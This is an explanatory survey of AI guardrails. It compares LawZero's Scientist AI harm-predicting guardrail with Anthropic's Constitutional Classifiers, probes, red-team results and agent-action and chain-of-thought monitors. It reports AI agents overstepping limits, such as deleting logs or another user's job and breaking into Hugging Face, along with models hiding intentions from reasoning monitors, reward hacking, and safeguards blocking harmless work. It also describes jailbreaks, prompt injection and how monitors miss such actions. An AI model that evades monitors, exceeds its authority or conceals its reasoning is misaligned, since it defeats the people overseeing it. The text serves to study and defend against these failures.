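The rule depends on what releasing an output would cause, and releasing some predictions changes the outcome they predict. For example, a published warning of a bank run may start one, while a reassuring forecast may prevent one. Either forecast would then come true if released, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. The scaffold instead chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower probability of harm. The design keeps this choice out of the network because a hidden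 preference there could influence it without reducing accuracy.

### When acceptable steps add up

Several outputs can each pass the rule and still do harm together. Suppose the release threshold is 0.5 and an agent deletes the logs in ten batches. Each batch adds 0.4 to the log-odds of harm compared with stopping at that point, so each one passes. Together they add 4, which raises the risk from 0.1% to about 5%.

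The paper therefore also caps how far the log-odds of harm may rise over the whole deployment, compared with withholding every output. Obeying the release threshold doesn't guarantee staying under this cap. Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail with the exact posterior would stay under it, and they say developers must check or justify this assumption for each kind of harm and each deployment.

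One way to connect the two limits is to treat the total as a budget and divide it among the releases. If the cap is 2.3 and the system will make 100 releases, an even split allows 0.023 for each. The guardrail would then have to distinguish a risk of 0.100% from one of 0.102%, which would be hard for a learned estimator. The paper mentions budgets that the scaffold updates as it runs or resets between tasks, but leaves them to future work.

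### Training that ignores consequences

All of this depends on the Predictor answering honestly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) treats one restriction on training as central to the safety case. Developers may reward the Predictor for explaining a fixed set of data, but never for what happens after it answers.

The restriction covers the training objective, the updates to the network and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers couldn't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because that would favor self-fulfilling forecasts. They could add the observed outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. The Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers.

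Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically, and one of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance of an upward move equals the Predictor's published forecast if that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so a perfectly accurate predictor could steer the number toward any value.

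Their condition requires a predictor to treat futures alike if the prior doesn't distinguish them. Up and down are mirror images here, so a 60% forecast of "up" at +5 requires a 60% forecast of "down" at −5. A predictor steering toward +10 would break the condition because it would have to favor "up" in both places. Steering toward zero would satisfy it, since zero is its own mirror image. The kinds of steering the condition excludes therefore depend on the situation's symmetries.

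The exact posterior always meets the condition, but a partly trained network almost certainly doesn't, so the requirement applies to the training process rather than to each intermediate network. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strong and hard to verify by observing behavior.

### How rare dangerous predictors are

Real training stops short of the posterior, so the safety argument has to cover imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors into bands by loss, a measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. They call a predictor dangerous if it would exceed the limit on the whole trajectory even with the guardrail in place. Their main theorem is

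$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If no band started with more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training multiplied the share by at most 100, the chance of a dangerous result would be at most 1 in 10,000.

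The proof takes only a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The theorem requires $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be finite, but the bound is informative only if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is smaller than $1/R_{\text{shell}}$. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't confirm it. LawZero bases its claim that the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small under stated conditions on an argument that the factors should be small, rather than on measurements.

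The paper argues that serious harm would require many errors in the same direction, and that nothing in training favors such errors. It illustrates the first claim with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose gradually harming 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

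Almost all of that exponent comes from assuming that the misjudgments are independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume this. A single shared error could cause every misjudgment at once. Suppose one predictor in a million at a given loss treats a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery. It would approve all 10,000 replies for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a million, however many users or replies the example included.

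The blocking rule allows an even simpler shared error. A predictor that gives the same harm probability whether or not the scaffold releases an output never predicts an increase, so the guardrail never blocks anything. An untrained network that returns about 50% for every question comes close to this. Starting near 50% would make dangerous errors less likely, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, if the guardrail blocked above a fixed probability of harm, but their guardrail compares two probabilities. If the chatbot were harmful, a guardrail using most untrained predictors would let the harm through, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be close to 1.

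The paper's appendix gives a version of the bound that treats each loss band separately. This reduces the problem with untrained networks, because training should move the network out of the high-loss bands where they fall. It doesn't address misunderstandings that remain after training.

The paper responds to the shared-error objection by arguing that such errors should raise the predictor's loss. The design requires training to give weight to questions about safety, and a predictor with a mistaken idea of harm should tend to give inconsistent answers across paraphrases and logical consequences. The paper concedes that its rarity estimate can break down if the errors that matter for harm have little effect on the loss. A misunderstanding can also be consistent, in which case only informative data about the harm would expose it. The risk therefore depends on how common shared misunderstandings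 are, which nobody has measured for this design, so the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ is not a useful guide to it.

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ has a different weakness, which is that training can find functions that are extremely rare. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes attempts to predict what training will produce by counting the possible outcomes. Most functions that fit a training set would do badly on new data, yet trained networks usually do well, so training favors a small and unusual subset of the functions that fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues partly allow for this by counting from randomly initialized networks instead of from a list of all functions. Any remaining bias in training is included in $C_{\text{bad}}$.

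They also offer a weaker result that doesn't depend on $C_{\text{bad}}$. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the deployed system becomes as safe as a guardrail that uses the posterior itself. The result gives no assurance about a network whose training stops before that point.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden goals

A network may represent information internally that its answers don't reveal. Alignment researchers call the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". The Explainer is a partial solution, because slower answers must go through explicit statements in ordinary language, and the probabilities the Predictor gives those statements determine the result. An explanation that looked plausible but didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent and raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this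 works only for knowledge the system can put into words.

A harder case is an inner optimizer, a process within the network that pursues a goal even though the training objective didn't call for one. It might generate sensible explanations while biasing the safety-critical answers toward its goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would either appear in the explanations, where auditors might find it, or have to sustain a pattern of wrong answers, which would raise the loss and should be rare for the reasons above.

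The second half of that reply depends on the assumptions about $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$. Loss is also averaged over many questions, so a predictor that goes wrong on one question in a million may have almost no added loss unless training gives that question extra weight. The Predictor's quick answers come with no explanation to audit.

The posterior might also include a theory in which a malicious agent is behind the data. This is less worrying than it sounds because an accurate theory of such an agent also predicts the damage the agent would do, so giving the theory more weight raises the harm estimate.

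The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that if the project succeeds, it will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. The 2026 paper doesn't fully answer this objection, because its safety argument covers only the Predictor, and a system built around the Predictor can be an agent even if the Predictor isn't one.

### What the safety argument doesn't cover

The argument concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones. One command can delete the only copy of the logs, and a single estimate that is moderately too low could let it through. The PocketOS deletion was also a single call. Mistakes like these could cause much of the damage from agents that work on files and servers, but Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power from their scope.

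The argument also excludes deliberate misuse and adversarial queries, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the system will read. Contextualization should help with prompt injection, since "ignore previous instructions" would enter the system as something someone wrote on a web page, not as a command. Contextualization would not stop an attack on the software that performs it. The theorem measures danger against the posterior, so it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognize a hazard. Developers also have to choose which event counts as harm.

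*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system and recommends supplementing the Predictor's assessments with other, partly independent controls.

### Funding, plans and prototypes

As of early December 2026, LawZero has published no working prototype of Scientist AI, no measured results for its guardrail and no account of a deployment. In late November, its research page featured the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview and one experimental paper. The experiments found that existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect disturbances to their own internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. These results do not show how well Scientist AI would estimate harm.

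LawZero has money to build an honest harm predictor. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organization started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components. In September, BetaKit reported C$300 million in funding from the Canadian and German governments, along with plans for a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

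LawZero had roughly 40 staff and had not settled on an eventual product, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Bengio told CBS News that recent incidents had led LawZero to shift its research toward shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that a different way of training can avoid reward hacking, in which a system cheats on a task instead of doing what people asked.

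The shorter timetable may lead LawZero to depart from the design that its safety argument covers. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, told Patriquin that the group might integrate its core methodology into what companies such as Cohere have already built. If that meant fine-tuning an existing language model, the resulting model would not meet the paper's requirement to train only on contextualized data. Bengio and colleagues suggest such fine-tuning as an experiment, to test whether their training objective and data make a model safer or more accurate.

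## The case for trained refusals and classifiers

Trained refusals and safety classifiers already screen everyday traffic, so developers can measure how often these safeguards fail in real use and retrain them within weeks when someone finds a weakness. LawZero has not built its guardrail yet, so nobody knows how often it would miss harm.

Anthropic relies on these layers to release its strongest public model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations have to apply for it.

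### What refusal training achieves

In refusal training, developers grade a model's replies to harmful and harmless requests, and adjust the model toward declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. This works well when people ask for harmful help directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version, reports results for the model without its classifiers, on requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. With no system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), 94.67% of its replies to harmful requests gave no help with the harm, and it refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site raised the first figure to 99.53%, but the model then refused 0.34% of the harmless requests.

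Newer models don't always do better. The earlier Fable 5 scored 96.94% without a system prompt. Anthropic's reviewers also found that Fable 5.1 sometimes loosened limits it had set earlier in a conversation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), sees some further decline in the November model, though most rates remain very high. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refuses more legitimate ones.

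Refusal training does much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get help a model would normally refuse to give. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a large set of jailbreaks aimed at getting answers about chemical weapons, after discarding any that failed against a model without refusal training. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of the remaining jailbreaks, and adding classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

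### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The classifiers in that test are named after a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production, while the allowed content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed content essential for keeping wrongful refusals down, because a classifier trained only on weapons questions learns little about how a chemistry lesson differs from them.

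The second step turns the rules into training data. A language model without refusal training generates requests that span the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model generates new attacks. The developers then add ordinary harmless text. This gives them a large labeled dataset without having to collect examples from real criminals.

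They then fine-tune two language models on it. The input classifier reads the user's whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through without making users wait for the full answer.

To do this, the output classifier has to judge a text it has only partly seen. Each training example has a label $y$, which is 1 if the complete text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If $p_t$ is the classifier's score after $t$ tokens, training minimizes

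$$\lambda \, L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L(y, p_t)$$

where $L$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label, and $T$ is the length of the text. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the classifier able to predict ordinary text, which guards against overfitting. The sum trains the classifier to guess at every token how the whole answer will turn out.

In use, the first score above the threshold ends the answer, and a later low score can't undo that. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the training penalty from the current score to the highest score so far, completing the shift by three-quarters of the way through training. This discourages the classifier from reacting strongly to one alarming word in a harmless text. They made the shift gradual because penalizing the highest score from the start can make training unstable.

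Finally, the developers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false blocks. For example, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5% more of the longer WildChat conversations than the unguarded model did.

### The 2025 results

In the best-known result from the 2025 paper, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. The paper also reports that the classifiers add only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but that figure comes from a different system than the one people attacked.

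The attacks were red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to break a system to test it, and targeted a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these people spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports the participants submitted got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine got more than six answered in that much detail. One report looked like a complete success at first, but it resulted from a flaw in the software around the classifiers.

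The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Such a strict system is also harder to attack successfully, so the result is weaker evidence about usable classifiers than it seems.

The 0.38 points come from a later system that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 real conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations. The system increased the compute needed to generate the model's answers by 23.7%. The 95% result against jailbreaks also comes from this system, but the test was automated, and no human red team had attacked this version. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider set of weapons, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

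The same paper measures each layer's contribution on a sample of prompts from the human attackers. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

### What the 2026 version changed

Further testing revealed weaknesses that the first red team had missed. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found 13 high-risk breaches of a system with separate input and output classifiers, including four universal jailbreaks that took an average of 27 hours to discover. A breach counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

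The first change was the exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together. It increased compute use by 50% because a larger model now processed the answers.

The second change was to use two stages. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can flag traffic more readily because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

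The third change replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

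Training a probe to score unfinished text is difficult because two answers can open with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so it can score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also average over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't trigger the probe. The resulting score works well for deciding when to block, whether or not it can be read as a probability of harm.

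The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, almost matching a classifier built from a full language model. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which decides by a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

| System | High-risk breaches | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
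|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours making 198,000 queries to the final system. The one high-risk breach took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The system's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. If separate input and output classifiers add roughly the 23.7% inference overhead measured in 2025, the final system adds about 1%.

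The new design clearly uses less computing. Its gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would average between three and four breaches, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and the payments to attackers also changed between tests. The evidence favors the new design, but it would take many more attacks to show how much more robust it is.

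### Newer models and newer tests

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement applied to cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic for anything related to the subject, and a trained classifier then helps decide what to block. On most of Anthropic's products, a user whose request is blocked gets an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

Three outside groups tested these safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. Its testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. They did get one in each of four sessions, but each time a less capable second model supplied critical parts, and Anthropic expects that such models could have done about as well unaided. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon.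 Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to two of 200 questions, both on subjects with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

Anthropic also ran its own automated attacker, which learns which of its requests the safeguards blocked and can go back and try again. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 did. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests, the harmful help came from the older fallback model rather than the model whose abilities had prompted the extra safeguards.

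Government testers have been more successful at finding jailbreaks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute's team found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined. It also says that experts now take longer to find them, at least for some models and kinds of request. UKTN (2025) puts the increase at roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The UK government's summary adds that protection still varies between companies, so Anthropic's figures are a poor guide to the whole industry.

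A 40-fold increase is a large practical gain against someone who gives up after an evening. It matters less against a determined group, and even less if whoever finds the jailbreak publishes it, because others can then use it without searching for their own.

### What red-teaming can establish

A red team tests only the attacks that its members think of and have time to try, so it can miss breaches that others later find. Even attackers exactly like the testers would expect to find about six high-risk breaches in 10,000 hours, at a rate of one per 1,736 hours. A safeguard that broke every 25 hours on average would still survive a 74-hour test about one time in 20. Real attackers may also be better than the testers. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program, with substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage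 system without a probe, where the bounty hunters had found none.

Safeguards that withstand extensive testing can still be bypassed soon afterwards, as the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Anthropic said beforehand that hackers had tested the model extensively and none had got past its safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use*. A report from Amazon then described a way around them, which led the US government to impose export controls. The model was unavailable for about two weeks.

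Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned at the start of July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had been blocking out of caution. Defenders of classifiers see this as the system working as it should, because the developer closed a reported weakness within weeks. But the 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't estimate how well the classifier would block a new one. The Decoder reports that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often in everyday coding.

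Anthropic concedes that making a model fully robust is probably impossible. It defends classifiers anyway, on the view that the importance of a breach depends on how much it gives an attacker. Anthropic has proposed a scale that rates each jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A narrow breach that takes an expert weeks to find would rate low. Anthropic says it has found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1 in the most severe class.

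Sharma and colleagues support this view with a simple calculation. Making a weapon takes many steps, and the most successful participant in their trial got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a good answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and it favors the defender because it assumes that the steps are independent and ignores that an attacker who gets a poor answer can try again or look the step up elsewhere. Still, it explains why developers worry much more about universal jailbreaks than about single bad answers.

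The 2024 Bayesian bound would cover even attacks that nobody has thought of, but only if its assumptions hold. Red-teaming doesn't depend on those assumptions. It measures the system as it really runs, including mistakes in the surrounding software, but covers only the attacks that people tried. For a company that has to decide this month whether to release a model, the measurement is more useful because the bound's assumptions can't be checked.

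### Harmless requests that get blocked

The 0.05% refusal rate in the 2026 paper was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's strongest models have stricter safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since 5% is an upper limit and a session can contain many exchanges. Fable's safeguards also cover far more topics, including most biology research and much of professional security work. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter asked Fable "What is protein?" and got an answer from an older model.

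Many of these blocks are deliberate. Anthropic lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and calls the harmless requests that this blocks a safety margin. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In biology, the purpose of some requests also isn't clear from the text. Anthropic's example is scientists who must produce the compounds that cause a disease in order to study a treatment for it.

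Safeguards also disrupt work outside the blocked subjects. Paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the safeguards interrupt tasks that have nothing to do with hacking. The base-rate problem applies here too. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, a system that flags 0.05% of exchanges could be correct in at most 2% of its flags.

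Retraining has quickly reduced the problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that total blocks fell by about a further 55% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, with cybersecurity blocks down by 60% and biology blocks by 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the earlier versions blocked many requests for no benefit, and a developer could learn this only by running the classifiers on real traffic.

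A wrongful block also does less damage when an older model answers instead, and researchers with a legitimate need can apply for access to Mythos. Granting that access depends on knowing who is asking, which no classifier can reliably infer from text.

### Harms outside the written categories

A classifier looks for what its constitution describes. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as fixing known flaws. They exclude fraud without malware, game cheating and several other subjects, some of which have their own classifiers. Developers can extend the coverage only to categories that someone has thought of. To do so, they rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain, as Sharma and colleagues did when they moved from the prototype's constitution to one for chemical weapons.

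The office agent's log deletion shows how a classifier can miss a harm even when its rules mention the subject. Anthropic lists log tampering among the prohibited uses, because intruders erase logs to hide their tracks, and general IT administration among the benign ones. An employee who wants to free up space on a shared drive clearly belongs in the second group, so a well-trained classifier should allow the command. Neither category depends on whether the archive holds another copy. These classifiers are designed to detect people trying to misuse a model, and nobody here is doing that. The danger is that an agent will carry out a reasonable request in a damaging way, which monitors are designed to catch.

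## Monitors that check what an agent does

A chatbot's harmful answer does no damage until someone acts on it, but an agent's tool call takes effect as soon as it runs, and its text may look harmless. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A text filter would not flag the request or the command, but the job might have belonged to someone else.

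Harm can also build up over several calls, as in the example of the logs deleted in ten batches. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that may send each recipient only a certain amount of money per day. A check that evaluates each transfer separately can't enforce that limit. Different kinds of steps can also combine to cause harm. The office agent could move the old logs to a temporary folder, which is easy to undo, and later empty that folder as routine housekeeping.

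### Text filters applied to actions

Ray measured how well Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's content classifier, works on agents. On 60 tool calls assembled for the test, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the harmless calls. Ray then tested it on material from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. It flagged only 54% of the planted instructions, and it also flagged 10% of the users' real requests.

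Some planted instructions look like ordinary requests and are wrong only because they didn't come from the user. Ray concludes that categories written for harmful content transfer only partly to agents. The second figure is rough because it comes from 35 planted instructions, which Llama Guard received as single sentences without the history a monitor would normally have.

A text filter can also block legitimate actions. *Parallax* (2026) describes a classifier trained to recognize prompt injection in text. It blocked 14 of 50 legitimate agent actions, including file edits and emails, with complete confidence each time. When the developers sent those kinds of action to a language model that considered the context, the system blocked none of the 50. Fifty actions are too few to rule out a false-block rate of several percent.

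### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor is a list of rules that ordinary code can check. One rule might let the agent read any file in a project. Another might keep a running total of transfers to each recipient and block any transfer that would push that total over the daily limit. Ray proves that a gate can enforce rules like these exactly, and no persuasive wording from the agent can change the result.

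Rules work only when code can decide whether they apply. The rule "Never email personal information to an unapproved address" requires a judgment about what counts as personal information. A rule against deleting files in bulk would protect the office's logs, but it would also stop routine cleanups. People tend to loosen rules that block routine work. In June 2026, Anthropic found that about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything.

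Developers can also derive rules from past failures. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) condenses 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules. Each rule states when it applies, what to avoid, what to do instead and any exceptions. For example, if a test reveals a bug, the agent should fix the bug and not change the test, unless the task is to correct the test. AgentGuard adds the relevant rules to the agent's instructions but doesn't intercept actions, so an agent can still ignore a rule and cause harm.

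Dai and Wang tried the rules on 100 new tasks, each containing one step planted to provoke bad behavior. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, did each task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with an abnormal action, such as changing unrelated files or inventing a result, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%. Reviewers credited the rules with 129 safety gains in 300 runs and blamed them for 32 adverse effects. In 25 of those cases, the agent only left legitimate work undone. In the other seven, it misbehaved in a way it hadn't without the rules.

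The 32 adverse effects understate the rules' drawbacks, because 29 of the safety gains also came with some loss of legitimate work. Even so, the share of runs that succeeded in every respect rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments. Since every task contained a trap, the experiment can't show how often the rules would interfere with ordinary work.

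### A language model that judges each action

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project, since version control makes such edits easy to review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the model, which checks them against Anthropic's list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs. The model also checks whether the user authorized the action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model examines the script's contents as well as the command that starts it.

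When Anthropic included the agent's own messages and the results of its tool calls, the monitor got worse at judging whether the agent had overstepped. The version that left out both of these and the user's messages had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The deployed monitor's 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate is plausibly between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change worth its side effects. The monitor missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

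A test designed around unclear permission gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service, in which authorized and unauthorized targets were easy to confuse. The monitor missed 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorization and blocked 20% of the other 111. Fixed rules let some of these actions through before they reached the language model, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that reached it. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but the test targets the same weakness that Anthropic found in its real cases.

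Even a clear request can authorize a command with hidden effects. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular tool, and the monitor allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. The tool also replaced a source file with a one-line comment. Catching this would have required finding out what the tool did before running it, which guardrails that forecast consequences are meant to do.

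OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the damage it can do. A second agent reviews any action that would go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

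On artificial examples, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% probably overestimates the false-block rate, since users approve almost everything and some of those requests may have been ones that should have been rejected.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that none of the attacks succeeded against its newest models when the monitor was on. But only 0.09% succeeded without the monitor, so the models accounted for nearly all of the resistance. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewing agent may not account for the whole improvement. OpenAI has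 updated Auto-review since the test.

### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may detect a bad intention while the actions still look innocent. The Claude Code monitor doesn't receive this text, but Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. An action monitor can catch a harmful command even if the agent conceals its reasons.

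*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for chain-of-thought monitoring. The model has to need written reasoning for difficult tasks, and that reasoning has to be readable and reflect how the model reached its decision. The monitor has to recognize the harmful behavior, and do so better than it could from the actions alone.

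Experiments with misleading hints show how often the third condition fails. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a hint had influenced the answers of open-weight models. A monitor that read only the final answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. A monitor that also read the reasoning could have caught these, but in 11.8% of all the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint.

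In the most serious publicly acknowledged incident so far, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all tool use by its GPT-6 Astra model outside the company, but its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Google DeepMind also describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though still legible. If developers penalize a model during training for writing about bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and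 still act on them.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better. But if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's misbehavior was harder to see.

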